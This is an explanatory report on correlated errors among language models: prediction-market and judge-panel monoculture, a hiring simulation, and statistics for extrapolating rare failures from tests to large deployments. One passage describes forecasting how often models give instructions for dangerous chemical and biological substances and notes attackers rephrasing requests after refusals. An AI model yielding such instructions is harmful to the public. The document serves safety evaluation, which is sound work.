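In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues had ten copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers was correct. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, which makes the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters by the formula behind the design effect. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, and increasing the number of copies from five to 40 did not improve its accuracy. The questions concerned popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation.

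Part of the correlation comes from training on human preferences. In two versions of another model, Tulu 3, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 and from 0.47 to 0.75. Using different models helps somewhat, but the errors of different small models still correlated at 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent models.

Other measurements also show that using models from different companies does not guarantee independent answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%, but some agreement above those rates is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. More accurate models shared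 more errors, even when they came from different companies.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as those of different Gemini models (0.40). Between a leading model and an open-weight one, the correlation was only 0.07, so a somewhat weaker judge from outside the leading group may add more to a panel than another strong one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), majority votes fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of what independent judges would achieve, and judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing.

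*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that much of the apparent agreement between models disappears, and some of it reverses, once the analysis allows for some questions being harder than others. This matters for judging whether models are unduly alike, but shared errors still make a majority vote less reliable, whatever their cause.

### Twenty firms and one ranking

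The same dependence affects people when many institutions rely on similar models, which is called algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because its failures coincide.

Kim and co-workers simulated a labour market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants and rejects the other 75%. The share of applicants who get no interview anywhere depends on how similarly the firms rank them. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview. If all 20 used the same ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, which was the same at every firm, so the 20% is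 not a measure of injustice. An audit of one firm could not distinguish the three markets, because the firm's rejection rate would be 75% in each.

### From rare failures to large deployments

Some upward inferences are sound. If a behaviour occurs once in a million queries, and queries are independent, the chance of at least one case in ten million is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

and the expected number of cases is ten. A developer can conclude that the deployment will almost certainly produce the behaviour, although any single conversation almost certainly will not.

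The probability of at least one case depends on whether the outcomes are independent, but the expected number of cases does not. Suppose the ten million queries consist of 10,000 batches of 1,000 identical requests, and the model answers every request in a batch the same way. The chance of at least one case is then only about 1%, but if one occurs there will be 1,000, so the expected number is still ten.

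Queries need not be equally risky either. If query *i* has probability *pᵢ* and outcomes are independent,

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

For a given average risk, unequal probabilities never make this chance smaller. A change in the mix of queries is more serious. Suppose only one type of request triggers the behaviour, once in a thousand times, and such requests make up a thousandth of the test queries. If users make these requests a hundred times less often than in the test, the chance of at least one case in ten million queries falls to about 10%. If they make them ten times more often than in the test, the developer should expect 100 cases.

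The harder problem is measuring a rate of one in a million. A test of 1,000 queries without a failure is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 cases in ten million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of such a test by estimating the probability that each query produces the behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. They take the ten riskiest queries and fit a straight line:

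−log(−log *p*) = *c* + *d* × log *n*

where *p* is the risk that one query in *n* exceeds. Suppose this risk is one in 10⁶ for *n* = 100 and one in 10⁴ for *n* = 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on this line it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a risk of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60.

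The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions on how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% of the forecasts of the riskiest query were that close, and about a third were too low. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than checking every way of giving the same instructions.

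This is good enough to warn a developer that a model with no failures in testing may still fail in deployment, but the largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, and popular models answer billions of queries. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who rephrase a request after each refusal break that assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts.

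### From one model to "language models"

A single model is enough to show that a language model can do something, or to refute a claim that none does. A claim about language models in general needs a sample from a defined class, as with the chatbot catalogue. *From Prompts to Constructs* says researchers should repeat the test across prompts, tasks, model families and versions, or else limit the claim to the exact wording they used. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) sets a good example by calling its 62 systems a curated sample and applying its percentages only to that sample.

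A sample of models is less informative when some of them are versions of the same model. If 20 models drawn at random all show a behaviour, a researcher can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the class does. If the 20 are four near-identical versions of each of five models, that minimum falls to 55%.

They can also distort the percentage. Suppose nine of 12 models come from one developer, the other three each come from a different developer, and only the nine show the behaviour. Then 75% of the models show it, but only one of the four developers makes models that do. If the nine handle 95% of all conversations, most users are exposed to it. These figures measure different things, so anyone reporting that "most language models" behave this way has to state what they counted.

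Model names don't reliably show which models are related. Kim and co-workers found that models from the same company shared more errors on both leaderboards. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others when estimating quantities. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and co-workers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

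A narrow sample of models can also hide the errors they share. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models and adjusted for question difficulty, the models hardly seemed correlated, because any question that all of them missed counted as hard. The shared errors became visible when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right.
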